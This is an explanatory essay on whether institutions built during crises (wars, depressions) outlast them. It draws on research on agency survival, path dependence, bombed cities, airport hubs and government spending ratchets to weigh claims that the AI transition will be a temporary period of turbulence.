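# Do institutions built during a crisis outlast it? Historical evidence and the AI transition

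## What it means for a crisis-built institution to outlast its crisis

Wars, depressions, terrorist attacks and pandemics lead governments to take on powers they do not hold in ordinary times, and give some firms market positions they would not have gained through ordinary competition. A *crisis-built institution* is any law, agency, power, surveillance system or market position that was created or greatly enlarged in response to a crisis. How long these institutions last varies a great deal. Legislators close some wartime agencies soon after the war ends, while other emergency measures outlive everyone who voted for them.

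Political scientists have argued about the survival of government agencies since the middle of the twentieth century. Their debate now bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because several people who build it expect its arrival to bring a period of upheaval that will then pass. Even if they are right, the makeshift arrangements of that period may not pass with it, and there is a good deal of historical evidence on whether such arrangements do.

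### The claim that the turbulence is temporary

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the coming of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". By powerful AI he means systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, and he thought they might be only a year or two away. The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". Amodei rates humanity's odds as good and expects a "hugely better world" beyond the danger. He explicitly presents several of his proposals as stopgaps, including his measures against job losses, which range from better data to progressive taxation and are meant to gain time during "the transitional period".

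In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The question of whether crisis-built institutions outlast their crises also applies to these remedies, because a government that adopts one for a transitional period creates such an institution.

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had taken a calmer view in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people "capable of adapting to almost anything" and guessed that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". He pointed out that people found new work after the industrial revolution. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

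Philosophers who work on risks to humanity's survival discuss a more abstract version, a "time of perils" in which risk is unusually high and which humanity must get through to reach safety. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* traces the idea to Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the AI form of the argument, the danger ends only because people use that period to build AI that shares human aims and permanently protects civilisation against later threats.

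Neither Amodei nor Altman concludes that a temporary transition will leave no mark on what follows, and Amodei comes close to arguing the opposite. He fears that governments could use AI to repress their citizens in ways "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow", and that whoever leads in AI could use each generation of systems to build the next and become impossible to catch. He includes AI companies among the actors who might seize power, and he worries that a few very rich people could come to control government policy. His warning that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state describes a crisis-built institution almost exactly. Altman wants superintelligence to be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and expects many gradual changes to add up to something big.

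Altman's point about adaptation still needs a caveat, because people adapt to an arrangement by getting used to it, which is one way arrangements become permanent. Evidence that societies cope with upheaval is therefore weak evidence that they later undo the measures they took to cope.

### Two endings

What people build during a crisis can outlast it. The American Civil War ended in 1865, but it had a lasting effect on the width of railway track. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate on AI risk, the war and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single de facto standard gauge in place of more than twenty incompatible ones. This is an example of *path dependence*, in which earlier events that could have gone otherwise shape later outcomes. Once most lines had one gauge, a railway that chose another could not exchange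 wagons with its neighbours.

*Lock-in* is the extreme case, a large and lasting reduction in the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adopts a similar definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Society can keep changing after lock-in. If one of two rival countries becomes dominant, for example, its government may change many times afterwards, but the outcome of the contest still rules out many futures. The essay also claims that AI would make lock-in more likely than it has been in the past, which requires a separate argument.

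Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which the usual constraints on political actors loosen, so that they have more options and their choices matter more. Long periods of stability follow, so on this model even a brief crisis can have a long legacy.

The model does not show that every crisis works this way. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars invoke critical junctures casually, as a convenient starting point for explaining outcomes they already know. They also note rival accounts in which institutions change gradually, by accretion or drift. A lasting legacy is therefore a hypothesis to check against the evidence in each case.

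### Form, function and effects

Checking whether an institution has outlasted its crisis requires some agreement about what counts as an ending. Suppose a war cuts off a country's fuel imports, and parliament sets up a Fuel Control Board that may ration petrol and order every business to report its fuel stocks each week. These are *emergency powers*, meaning legal authority to act outside ordinary limits, which a government justifies by the crisis and presents as temporary. The Act contains a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends the Board on a set date unless parliament renews it. The clause settles the *default rule*, meaning what happens if nobody does anything. Without the clause, the Board would continue until its opponents found a majority to abolish it.

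The war ends and parliament abolishes the Board. In the same month it passes an Energy Act that lets the Ministry of Energy demand the weekly stock reports, and the Board's inspectors move to the ministry. The institution's *form* (its name, budget and legal existence) is gone, and so is rationing. A newspaper could truthfully report the end of wartime controls, but part of the institution's *function* survives, because the state still collects the reports. This transfer of an emergency rule into ordinary, permanent law is called *normalisation*.

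Ten years later the ministry drops the reports too. But during the war the Board had distributed fuel through three large companies to save itself trouble, and hundreds of small dealers had closed. The three companies still sell most of the country's fuel. Their dominance is an *effect* of the Board, and repealing the Acts does not reverse it. *Unwinding* means removing an institution's form, function and effects, which can go at different times or not at all.

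Real cases are also hard to classify. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Lewis (2002), who gives this example in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, observes that the federal government rarely gives up an authority once a law has granted it. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, looked for continuity in the staff instead. He used some 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to follow people whose agencies Congress had shut down after perceived failures. The closure typically had no discernible effect on their employment.

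One of his exceptions is a crisis-built institution, the Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors. It did its most lucrative work in the early 1950s, on Korean War contracts. Unusually, it operated under sunset rules and needed frequent reauthorisation. When reauthorisation failed in 1976, the Board should have lapsed by default, but Congress kept funding it until March 1979. For almost three years it recovered money and issued rules on doubtful legal authority. When the funding stopped, a group of senators tried to extend it until June and lost by about two to one.

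The Board ended 26 years after the fighting in Korea did. Even then, its opponents spoke of "mothballing" it until the next war and argued that other officials now did the job better by reviewing contracts in advance. The end came in 1976 if judged by the Board's legislation, or in 1979 if judged by its budget, though the policing of defence prices may not have ended at all.

### Measuring survival

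Two measurements make comparisons possible across many cases. The simpler one suits things that either exist or do not, such as agencies and statutes. The *hazard rate*, written *h*, is the chance that something still in existence ends in a given period, usually a year. If *h* stays constant, the share of an original group that survives after *t* years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

because in each year a fraction 1 − *h* of the remaining members gets through to the next.

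Lewis supplies the numbers for a worked case. He listed 426 American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and observed each one for every year of its life, which gave 6,550 agency-years. In that time 251 agencies ended. Dividing 251 by 6,550 gives a hazard rate of about 3.8% a year. At that rate 0.962 to the power of 25, or about 38% of agencies, would still exist after 25 years, and half would be gone in about 18. Small differences in the annual rate become large ones over decades:

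| Hazard rate per year | Surviving after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 3.8% (Lewis's average) | 68% | 38% | 14% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |

The 3.8% figure needs some caution because it covers federal agencies in general, most of which had nothing to do with a crisis. It also mainly measures survival of form, since Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, moved and changed its functions, even where its staff and some of its work carried on. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) reanalysed the same agencies in *Political Learning from Rare Events* and found that the risk of termination rises at first, peaks about five years after an agency starts work, and then declines. They attribute this to politicians waiting to learn how an agency performs, because closing one is costly and hard to reverse. An agency that survives its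 first decade is therefore safer than the formula implies, and the 50-year column probably understates long-run survival.

Lewis also estimates that agencies set up as temporary faced more than three times the hazard of termination that others did, and that those created by statute faced about half the hazard of those created by executive action. War raised the hazard roughly two and a half times because presidents reorganize the government to fight, so a crisis can end agencies as well as create them.

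For quantities such as public spending, staff numbers or a firm's market share, the right measure is the gap between the observed level and the *counterfactual trend*, an estimate of what the level would have been without the crisis. Suppose a government spends 10% of national income on the eve of a war, 40% at its height, and 15% ten years after the war, which lasted five years. This looks like a *ratchet effect* of five percentage points, meaning a rise in the state's size or powers during a crisis that is only partly reversed afterwards. But if spending had already been rising by 0.2 points a year, it would have reached 13% without the war, so the war accounts for only two points. If spending had been falling at the same rate, the war accounts for eight points.

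Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so any judgment of a crisis's legacy depends on how good the estimate is. This is why Capoccia and Kelemen insist on explicit counterfactual reasoning, and why *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a chapter on method in comparative politics, uses the conditions before the crisis as the baseline for judging its legacy.

### Why remembered examples mislead

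A list of emergency measures that never went away can make such measures seem more durable than they are, because of *survivorship bias*: the measures that survived come to mind more easily than those that ended. Suppose a war produces 100 new agencies with a hazard rate of 3.8% a year. Fifty years later about 14 remain, and an observer looking for agencies that date from the war will find those 14 and hardly any of the other 86.

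Scholars have made a similar mistake. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman published an influential study of 421 agencies in American executive departments, of which only 27 had ended. Lewis pointed out that the sample was biased towards durable agencies because it left out every agency created after 1923 that had ended before 1973. His own count included such agencies, and 251 of the 426 in it (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. (His article prints 62%, but Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%.) Lewis also suggests that older agencies have a reputation for permanence because few people now remember the ones that ended, such as the United States Shipping Board or the Railroad Administration, which ran the railways in the First World War.

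Official lists of abolished agencies tend to understate how much survives a crisis. Such a list records the end of the Fuel Control Board but not the stock reports that the ministry kept receiving. People tend to remember more surviving than actually did, and the two errors need not cancel out.

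## How a temporary shock can have permanent effects

The share of crisis-built institutions that last does not explain how an arrangement can outlast its original cause. The economist Brian Arthur worked out one answer while studying how technologies drive each other out of a market. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) used a model small enough to work through by hand, and political scientists later borrowed the idea.

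### How an early choice reinforces itself

A process has *increasing returns* when each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive relative to the alternatives. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's work: high set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. All four could help the three companies that came to dominate fuel sales under the imaginary Fuel Control Board stay dominant, even though parliament has abolished the Board. They built depots during the war, and a newcomer would have to pay for its own. Their staff learned to run a national network. Garages bought pumps that fit the companies' tankers and would have to buy new pumps to change supplier. Banks expect the three companies to stay in business and therefore lend to them cheaply, which helps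 them stay in business.

The money spent on the depots is a *sunk cost*, meaning that nobody can get it back. Economists usually advise people to ignore sunk costs, but Pierson thinks the term is misleading here because past spending that still brings benefits is relevant to the choice. Suppose the existing depots earn 10 million a year, and a better network would earn 12 million but cost 100 million to build. At a 3% discount rate, an extra 2 million a year forever is worth about 67 million today, so the better network is not worth its cost, even if it would have been the obvious choice before the war, when the country had neither.

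People also come to depend on an institution. They train for it, build working relationships around it and sometimes base their political identity on it. If the ministry dropped the stock reports, the Board's inspectors would lose their careers, while each business that files the reports would save perhaps an hour a week. The inspectors therefore have a stronger reason to write to parliament, and that reason doesn't depend on the war.

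### Arthur's adoption model

In Arthur's model two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. Half of them, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. Each user's payoff has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters, *n*. An R user gets $a_R + r n_A$ from A and $b_R + r n_B$ from B, where $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$. An S user gets $a_S + s n_A$ from A and $b_S + s n_B$ from B, where $b_S$ is larger. An S user therefore gives up B and joins the other side once

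$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

S users switch to A once its lead in adopters exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by their gain from each extra adopter. R users switch to B when its lead passes the corresponding threshold.

Suppose each type values its preferred option at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 to its value. The critical lead is then (10 − 8)/0.5, or 4 adopters.

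| Earlier adopters of A and B | R user's payoff from A and B | S user's payoff from A and B | What the next user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 and 8 | 8 and 10 | Follows own preference |
| 12 and 8 | 16 and 12 | 14 and 14 | R takes A, S is indifferent |
| 13 and 8 | 16.5 and 12 | 14.5 and 14 | Takes A, whatever the type |
| 48 and 8 | 34 and 12 | 32 and 14 | Takes A, whatever the type |

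Until one side leads by more than 4, the lead moves like a running tally of coin tosses, up one when an R user arrives and down one when an S user does. It eventually reaches 5 in one direction, and everyone after that chooses the leader. If indifferent users stick with their own preference, the lead takes 25 adopters on average to reach 5, and each technology has an even chance of winning.

Suppose a wartime ministry buys A for the first three users and then closes. A now needs a net gain of two more users to take the whole market, while B needs a net gain of eight. The standard formula for such random walks puts A's chance of winning at 80%, up from 50% without the ministry's purchases. If the ministry had bought A for the first five users, A would have been certain to win.

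Reversing the outcome later is expensive. With 48 users of A and 8 of B, a subsidy of 17 to each new buyer of B would change nobody's choice, because even S users gain 18 more from A than from B. A subsidy above 22 would lead every new buyer to choose B and eventually drive A out. Arthur concluded that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has almost no options between having no effect and overturning the market. The winning technology is also not necessarily the better one.

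All of this depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, and when returns diminish like this, users move towards the less-used option. In Arthur's model, the market then settles at an even split, whatever happened early on. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. In either case, a ministry's three purchases would have no lasting effect. A temporary shock therefore has permanent effects only under certain conditions, which need to be checked.

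The 1983 model leaves out expectations. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that rational expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends the argument to people's habits of handing work to AI. Delegating without much checking can suit each person and still lower the standards everybody relies on. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

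### Whether politics is stickier than markets

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to reverse. A law binds even the people who voted against it, whereas an employee with a bad boss can look for another job. Political effort often succeeds only if many others join in, so people back the party or lobby they expect to succeed. Officeholders can turn a small advantage into a larger one by rewriting the rules in their own favour. (AI could strengthen this mechanism.) Politics also has no equivalent of a price to show that an arrangement is failing.

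Markets also correct mistakes in ways that politics mostly cannot. A rival firm can bankrupt an inefficient one, but an inefficient ministry has no rival to replace it. Reform hurts politicians now and benefits their successors. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010, meaning the finances of Social Security, the public pension scheme. The people who design institutions also deliberately make them hard to change, because their opponents may soon be in office.

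Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol for evidence that organisations persist. Skocpol tracked 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it in the late 1990s. That is impressive, but the other 21 did not manage fifty years, and the list includes only groups that had grown very large.

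The best-known objection comes from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argued that path dependence matters only when somebody could have made a better choice with the knowledge of the time. In such cases, they argued, investors can profit by backing the better option, so patents, property rights and capital markets should make avoidable mistakes rare. A FindLaw article similarly reserves the term "lock-in" for cases in which people know of a better alternative and switching would not cost much. Critics have used such reasoning against Arthur's favourite examples, including the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop typewriter keys from jamming.

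Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital against the gains from a better ministry. This seems right, but there is a more basic reply. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether an outcome is inefficient, and an institution built in a crisis can last without being inefficient. The fuel depots fail FindLaw's test because replacing them would cost too much, and the three companies would still dominate the country's fuel sales decades later.

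Pierson himself raises a stronger objection, that governments can order everyone to switch at once. The British government did this with the metric system, a change that markets would not have produced. He considers that an easy case because the main difficulty was getting people to move together, and he thinks fundamental reforms with high switching costs are rare.

The records of American agencies only partly fit his argument. More than half of the agencies Lewis counted had ended, which would be surprising if political institutions generally became harder to remove with every year. Increasing returns would predict the later fall in risk that Carpenter and Lewis found, but their own explanation, political learning, fits it equally well. The bias towards the status quo also depends on the law's default rule, since inaction ends a measure that needs a vote to continue.

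### Why the timing of a crisis matters

Increasing returns would explain why choices made during a critical juncture, in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, still matter long after it ends. Pierson adds that a small event at the right moment can have large consequences, and that a big event may have none if it comes too late.

He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mixture could be almost anything, and the early draws largely settle it. Suppose a crisis adds ten red balls. If this happens at the start, red makes up 11 of the 12 balls, and its expected final share is 92%. If the urn already holds 500 of each colour, the expected share is 50.5%. A crisis should therefore have the largest lasting effect on a field that is still new, such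 as air travel in the 1940s.

### Bombed cities and a divided country

Economists have tested these ideas on shocks that clearly ended. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied the Allied bombing of Japan. The raids hit 66 cities, destroyed almost half of the buildings in them and killed about 300,000 people. About 80% of the 303 cities in the sample, including large ones such as Kyoto, were almost untouched, so Davis and Weinstein could compare them with the bombed cities.

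Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the part of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 that came from the bombing, then estimated how growth after 1947 related to that part. A coefficient of 0 would mean that bombed cities never recovered from the shock, and −1 that they recovered fully. The estimate was −1.048 for growth up to 1960. After they controlled for each city's prewar growth, it was −0.759 by 1960 and −1.027 by 1965. The typical city had returned to its prewar growth path within twenty years.

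Government money does not explain why Japan's bombed cities recovered. The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96%, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees do not fully explain the recovery either, because the atomic bomb killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's people and the city still regained its pre-war trend, a little later than others. Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that even particular industries tended to return to the places that had lost them.

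Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery of bombed cities to lasting advantages of location, such as a harbour or a plain, which bombs do not remove. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024) complicates this explanation. It uses block-level records from Hiroshima to show that the destroyed centre recovered within five years. Its model reproduces the recovery only when there are strong gains from being near other people and firms, and with gains that strong, a different layout could also have lasted. On this reading, people rebuilt the old centre because they expected others to do so, and these increasing returns restored the prewar city.

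*History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) found the opposite in Germany. Berlin was the country's air hub before the war, with 30.8% of passengers in 1937 against Frankfurt's 9.5%. The post-war division left West Berlin about 200 kilometres inside communist territory, and by 1988 Berlin had 8.4% of West German passengers and Frankfurt 36.5%. Reunification in 1990 removed the cause of the move, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. Redding and colleagues compared the trends in the two airports' shares in 1980–89 and 1992–2002. The difference between the two airports' changes in trend was close to zero and not statistically significant (p = 0.854).

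To check whether Frankfurt had simply become the better site, the three economists counted the passengers who began their journeys within 50 kilometres of each airport in 2002. They found 4.55 million for Frankfurt and 5.07 million for Berlin. Frankfurt's lead came from passengers who were changing planes or had travelled from further away, and these passengers use whichever airport is the hub. The economists also compared the gain from moving the hub with the cost. If another city could attract 2.5 million more passengers a year at a profit of 10 euros each, the gain would be worth 0.86 billion euros in today's money. Berlin's planned new terminal, with at most a third of the capacity needed to replace Frankfurt, was going to cost about 2 billion, so moving the hub would cost more than it gained. The fuel depots would survive for the same reason.

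Frankfurt's position also originated in a crisis. Before the war, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne had passenger shares much like Frankfurt's. In 1948 the US military chose Frankfurt as the European terminal for its air transport service. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that year, Frankfurt became the main airport for the airlift and gained a second runway. The airlift lasted little more than a year, but Redding and colleagues think this early advantage is the most likely reason that Frankfurt became the hub instead of one of its rivals.

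Bombing destroyed buildings, but it left roads and property rights intact and created no rival city to move to. The heaviest raids lasted only about five months. Germany's division lasted more than forty years, and in the 1980s fewer than one in ten West Germans expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines and governments had good reason to pay for a substitute. According to Redding and colleagues, a temporary shock has permanent effects only if it is bad enough to make moving worth the sunk cost and if, once it ends, the old site's remaining advantage is too small to justify paying that cost again. In most Japanese cities, the bombing was probably never bad enough to make moving worth the cost.

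In June 1991 the German parliament voted to move itself and most ministries back to Berlin, but the air hub did not return. Parliament could move the ministries with one vote, whereas moving the hub would have required airlines, airports and connecting passengers to change their plans together.

One airport is weak evidence for a general rule, and Redding and colleagues chose air hubs partly because their large sunk costs make this kind of persistence likely. Most of the bombing studies they survey, including work on Vietnam, found that the bombed areas recovered, though two on West German cities found some permanent change.

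### The dispute over centuries of persistence

Some economists have made much bolder claims, linking the slave trade to poverty in Africa today, and medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis in the same German towns. If these findings hold, the effects of an upheaval can last for centuries.

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts the statistics. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 250 towns may provide far less information than 250 independent observations would. Two variables that change gradually across a map can also appear related by chance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) showed that regressing one set of artificial noise on another often produces impressive results when neighbouring values are realistically similar, and then reanalysed 27 published studies. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies. The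 estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost statistical significance.

Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the method in a later paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. A result usually counts as significant when its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2. For unrelated variables, this should happen about 5% of the time, but it happened 38% of the time in their simulations of 250 imaginary towns. They also re-estimated one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies, adding flexible controls for geographical trends and usually treating the data as four large blocks. Only two results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at 10%.

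Conley and Kelly concede much of what a defender of these studies might say. They say they are not trying to disprove any single study, and that a paper's other regressions may hold up even if the one they tested does not. They also stress that a statistically insignificant effect may still be real, and conclude that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". A defender could add that a test with only four blocks will miss many real effects of moderate size.

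The criticism leaves century-long legacies unproven, which weakens any argument that uses them to show how long a crisis's effects can last. It applies less to the airport study, which follows the same places before and after shocks with known dates. Bombed cities did lie near one another, so Davis and Weinstein's standard errors may be too small. But their main estimate is about eleven standard errors from zero, above the threshold of 4.4 that Conley and Kelly derived from simulated noise.

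## How much of the state's growth in a crisis is reversed

Cities and airports make good test cases because their shocks have clear dates. But most institutions built in a crisis belong to the state, and states keep long records of their spending and of the agencies they open and close.

### Public spending after the two world wars

British public spending rose from 9% of national output in 1890 to 37% in 1955. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found a series of plateaus, each higher than the last, with peaks between them in 1900, 1918, 1943 and 1952, when the country was fighting or rearming.

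They called the jump from one plateau to the next the displacement effect, and explained it by assuming that governments like to spend, that citizens dislike paying taxes, and that governments have to take some account of what citizens want. In quiet times people have a fairly fixed idea of a tolerable tax rate, so spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, even if people want more schools or hospitals. During a major war people accept taxes they would have refused before, and afterwards they are used to them. They wrote that it is "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it ...". When a Conservative government presented its first budget after the Second World War, members of Parliament said little about a tax burden far above that of 1937 and argued instead about who should gain or lose from the latest changes.

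Higher taxes allowed governments to spend more, but don't explain why they wanted to. Part of the reason is that wars leave governments with continuing costs, such as pensions and interest on debt. Peacock and Wiseman also describe an "inspection effect", in which war forces officials to notice problems they had overlooked. The Napoleonic Wars revealed how poorly educated the poor were. In the Second World War, bombing forced the state to step in for the voluntary hospitals, and the National Health Service followed.

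Peacock and Wiseman tested whether war costs alone had produced the plateaus by subtracting war-related spending, and then peacetime defence as well. The plateaus remained, and they also appeared in figures corrected for prices and population. By contrast, they found no lasting increase in British spending from the unemployment of the 1930s.

They do not say that every upheaval raises spending permanently. They concede that support for welfare spending had been growing since at least 1906, when a reforming Liberal government won office, and that the vote was spreading to people who stood to gain from such spending. Some of the rise would therefore have happened without the wars. Later tests on British figures going back to 1836 show four breaks in the ratio of spending to output, only two of which coincide with major social upheavals.

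The American economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known version of the ratchet argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divides the ratchet into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a period at full size, retrenchment, and then normal growth again from a higher base. Retrenchment can be large, but the state remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. If it eventually returns to the size it would have had anyway, then on Higgs's definition the crisis was a passing event, even if the return took a long time.

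Higgs thinks the state stays larger after a crisis than it was before, partly because agencies and their clients defend themselves, but mainly because the crisis changes what people believe a government may do. Officials under pressure tend to prefer controls to taxes, since controls hide the cost. Conscription, for example, lets the treasury pay soldiers less than the market wage, and the conscripts bear the difference. Officials then get better at running the controls, some citizens profit from them, and the tyranny that critics predicted does not happen. By the end of the crisis, many people tolerate powers they would once have opposed.

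### Spikes, steps and changes of slope

A crisis can affect spending in three ways, and a test has to keep them apart. A simple version looks like this:

$$g_t = a + bt + \alpha C_t + \beta P_t + \gamma P_t (t - T) + e_t$$

Here $g_t$ is government spending in year *t* as a percentage of national income, and $a + bt$ is the counterfactual trend. $C_t$ equals 1 during the crisis and 0 otherwise. $P_t$ equals 1 in every year after the crisis ends in year *T*, and $e_t$ is noise. The coefficient α then measures the temporary spike, β a permanent step, and γ a change in the rate of growth. Suppose three countries fight the same war and come out of it with different values of β and γ:

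| What the war leaves behind | Gap above trend after 1 year | After 15 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (β = 0, γ = 0) | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| A step (β = 3, γ = 0) | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| A steeper slope (β = 0, γ = 0.2) | 0.2 points | 3 points | 8 points |

Anyone who looked only at year 15 would think the second and third countries had the same legacy.

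Spending is high this year partly because it was high last year, so a temporary spike can take a long time to fade. If extra spending falls by a fifth each year, a 30-point wartime spike still leaves 3.2 points after ten years and about a third of a point after twenty. A slow decline will look like a permanent increase in a test that ignores this *serial correlation*.

In *War Making and State Making* (1985), Rasler and Thompson used intervention models to estimate how much a war added to government spending and taxes, beyond what their past values would predict, and whether the addition lasted. The data cover Britain from 1700, the United States from 1792, France from 1815 and Japan from 1878, in each case up to about 1980. The most extensive wars, which Rasler and Thompson call global wars, tended to cause abrupt and permanent shifts, while most other wars between states had only temporary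 effects. The permanent shifts appeared in civilian as well as military spending, and they appeared before 1900, so the modern welfare state cannot be the whole explanation. Rasler and Thompson warn that the pattern does not hold everywhere, and there have been only a handful of global wars since 1700.

The American record fits the ratchet less well than its reputation suggests. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined federal spending since 1800 and initially found four apparent ratchets, from the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and serial correlation, Holcombe could clearly identify only those from the First World War and the Depression, both closely tied to a major change in the underlying growth rate. The ratchet from the Second World War, the country's largest mobilisation,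 was no longer clearly identifiable.

Tullock's *Government Spending* describes American spending before 1929 as rising in each war and then taking some time to fall back. The effects of the First World War had not quite gone by 1929, so the trend up to then slopes very slightly upward. A rapid and steady rise began in the second quarter of the twentieth century. Tullock thinks nobody has explained either the earlier pattern or the later rise.

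On this evidence, the American pattern owes more to the 1930s, when the rate of spending growth changed, than to any war. But a depression does not produce such a change by itself. In the 1890s a run of recessions came close to the Great Depression in severity, yet federal spending per person grew by only 3.3% a year, against 12.1% in the 1930s. Britain also went through the Depression, but without the lasting step up in spending that Peacock and Wiseman looked for. It must also have mattered what Americans in the 1930s had come to expect of the federal government and whom they elected.

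Sweden is often used to test whether big government needs a crisis. It stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government is one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. The economist Tyler Cowen used it as an argument against Higgs. On Econlib (2014), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that neutrality had been nearly as expensive as fighting. During the Second World War, the government's share of national output rose by about 25 percentage points in Sweden, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that this was worse for Higgs, because Sweden had gone through a wartime crisis and then returned to its trend. Looking at the same chart, Caplan thought that the trend itself had steepened in the 1930s and that some of the wartime rise had lasted.

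More recent work on the ratchet doesn't settle the matter. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a set of papers that apply Higgs's model to nuclear weapons, policy towards China and Covid-19 vaccines. It begins with the growth of American government. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, while state and local employment rose from about 4.6 million in 1955 to some 20 million. Figures for two dates cannot show a ratchet, because steady growth would produce the same figures. The population also more than doubled over that period, so the federal workforce shrank relative to it. Most of the increase was in the state and local governments that run schools and police forces, rather than in the federal government, which fights the wars.

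One paper in the collection describes a second crisis that arrived before the state had finished shrinking after the first. The United States built nuclear weapons against Nazi Germany, then expanded its arsenal against the Soviet Union, and began reducing it only in the mid-1960s. Britain's spending peaks, in 1943 and 1952, were also only nine years apart. When crises come this close together, nobody can observe how far the state would have shrunk after the first one.

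### Recessions and growth crises

Recessions are milder than wars but much more frequent, so economists can estimate their average effect on government spending. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, studied 22 rich OECD countries between 1975 and 1998. They hypothesized that governments spend more in recessions to support the economy, then cut back by less in good years because interest groups can see that money is available.

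For every percentage point by which a country's growth in a year fell short of its own average, the ratio of spending to GDP rose by about 1.8%. For every point by which growth beat the average, the ratio fell by only about 0.7%. The difference, slightly more than 1%, is the ratchet. A country that spends 36% of GDP and has one year of growth a point below average and another a point above it ends up spending about 36.4%.

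These increments do not accumulate for ever, because the model also includes a pull back towards the level beyond which policymakers think further spending is not worth its cost. This pull offsets the ratchet once spending is about 2% of GDP higher than it would be without the ratchet. Average spending in these countries rose by 8.5 points of GDP between 1974 and 1998, from 27.4% to 35.9%, so the ratchet accounts for roughly a quarter of the rise.

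The estimate is an average across countries. When Hercowitz and Strawczynski let the ratchet differ by country, it was positive in 16 of the 22 but statistically significant in only three, which they attributed to the few years of data for each. They found no evidence that the ratchet was stronger under weak governments than under strong ones. A ratchet also does not guarantee growth, since central government spending fell slightly as a share of GDP in the United States, Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands over the period.

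Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, widened the sample to 69 countries and examined regulation as well as spending. Growth crises between 1975 and 2015 led to larger increases in both under left-wing governments. Some of the crisis policies tended to become permanent whatever the ideology of later governments. Rolling back the state seemed possible, but on average the governments that might have been expected to do so did not clearly reduce it. This is weaker than Higgs's claim, since the initial expansion depended on who held power, but it supports the view that the state's growth in a crisis is only partly reversed.

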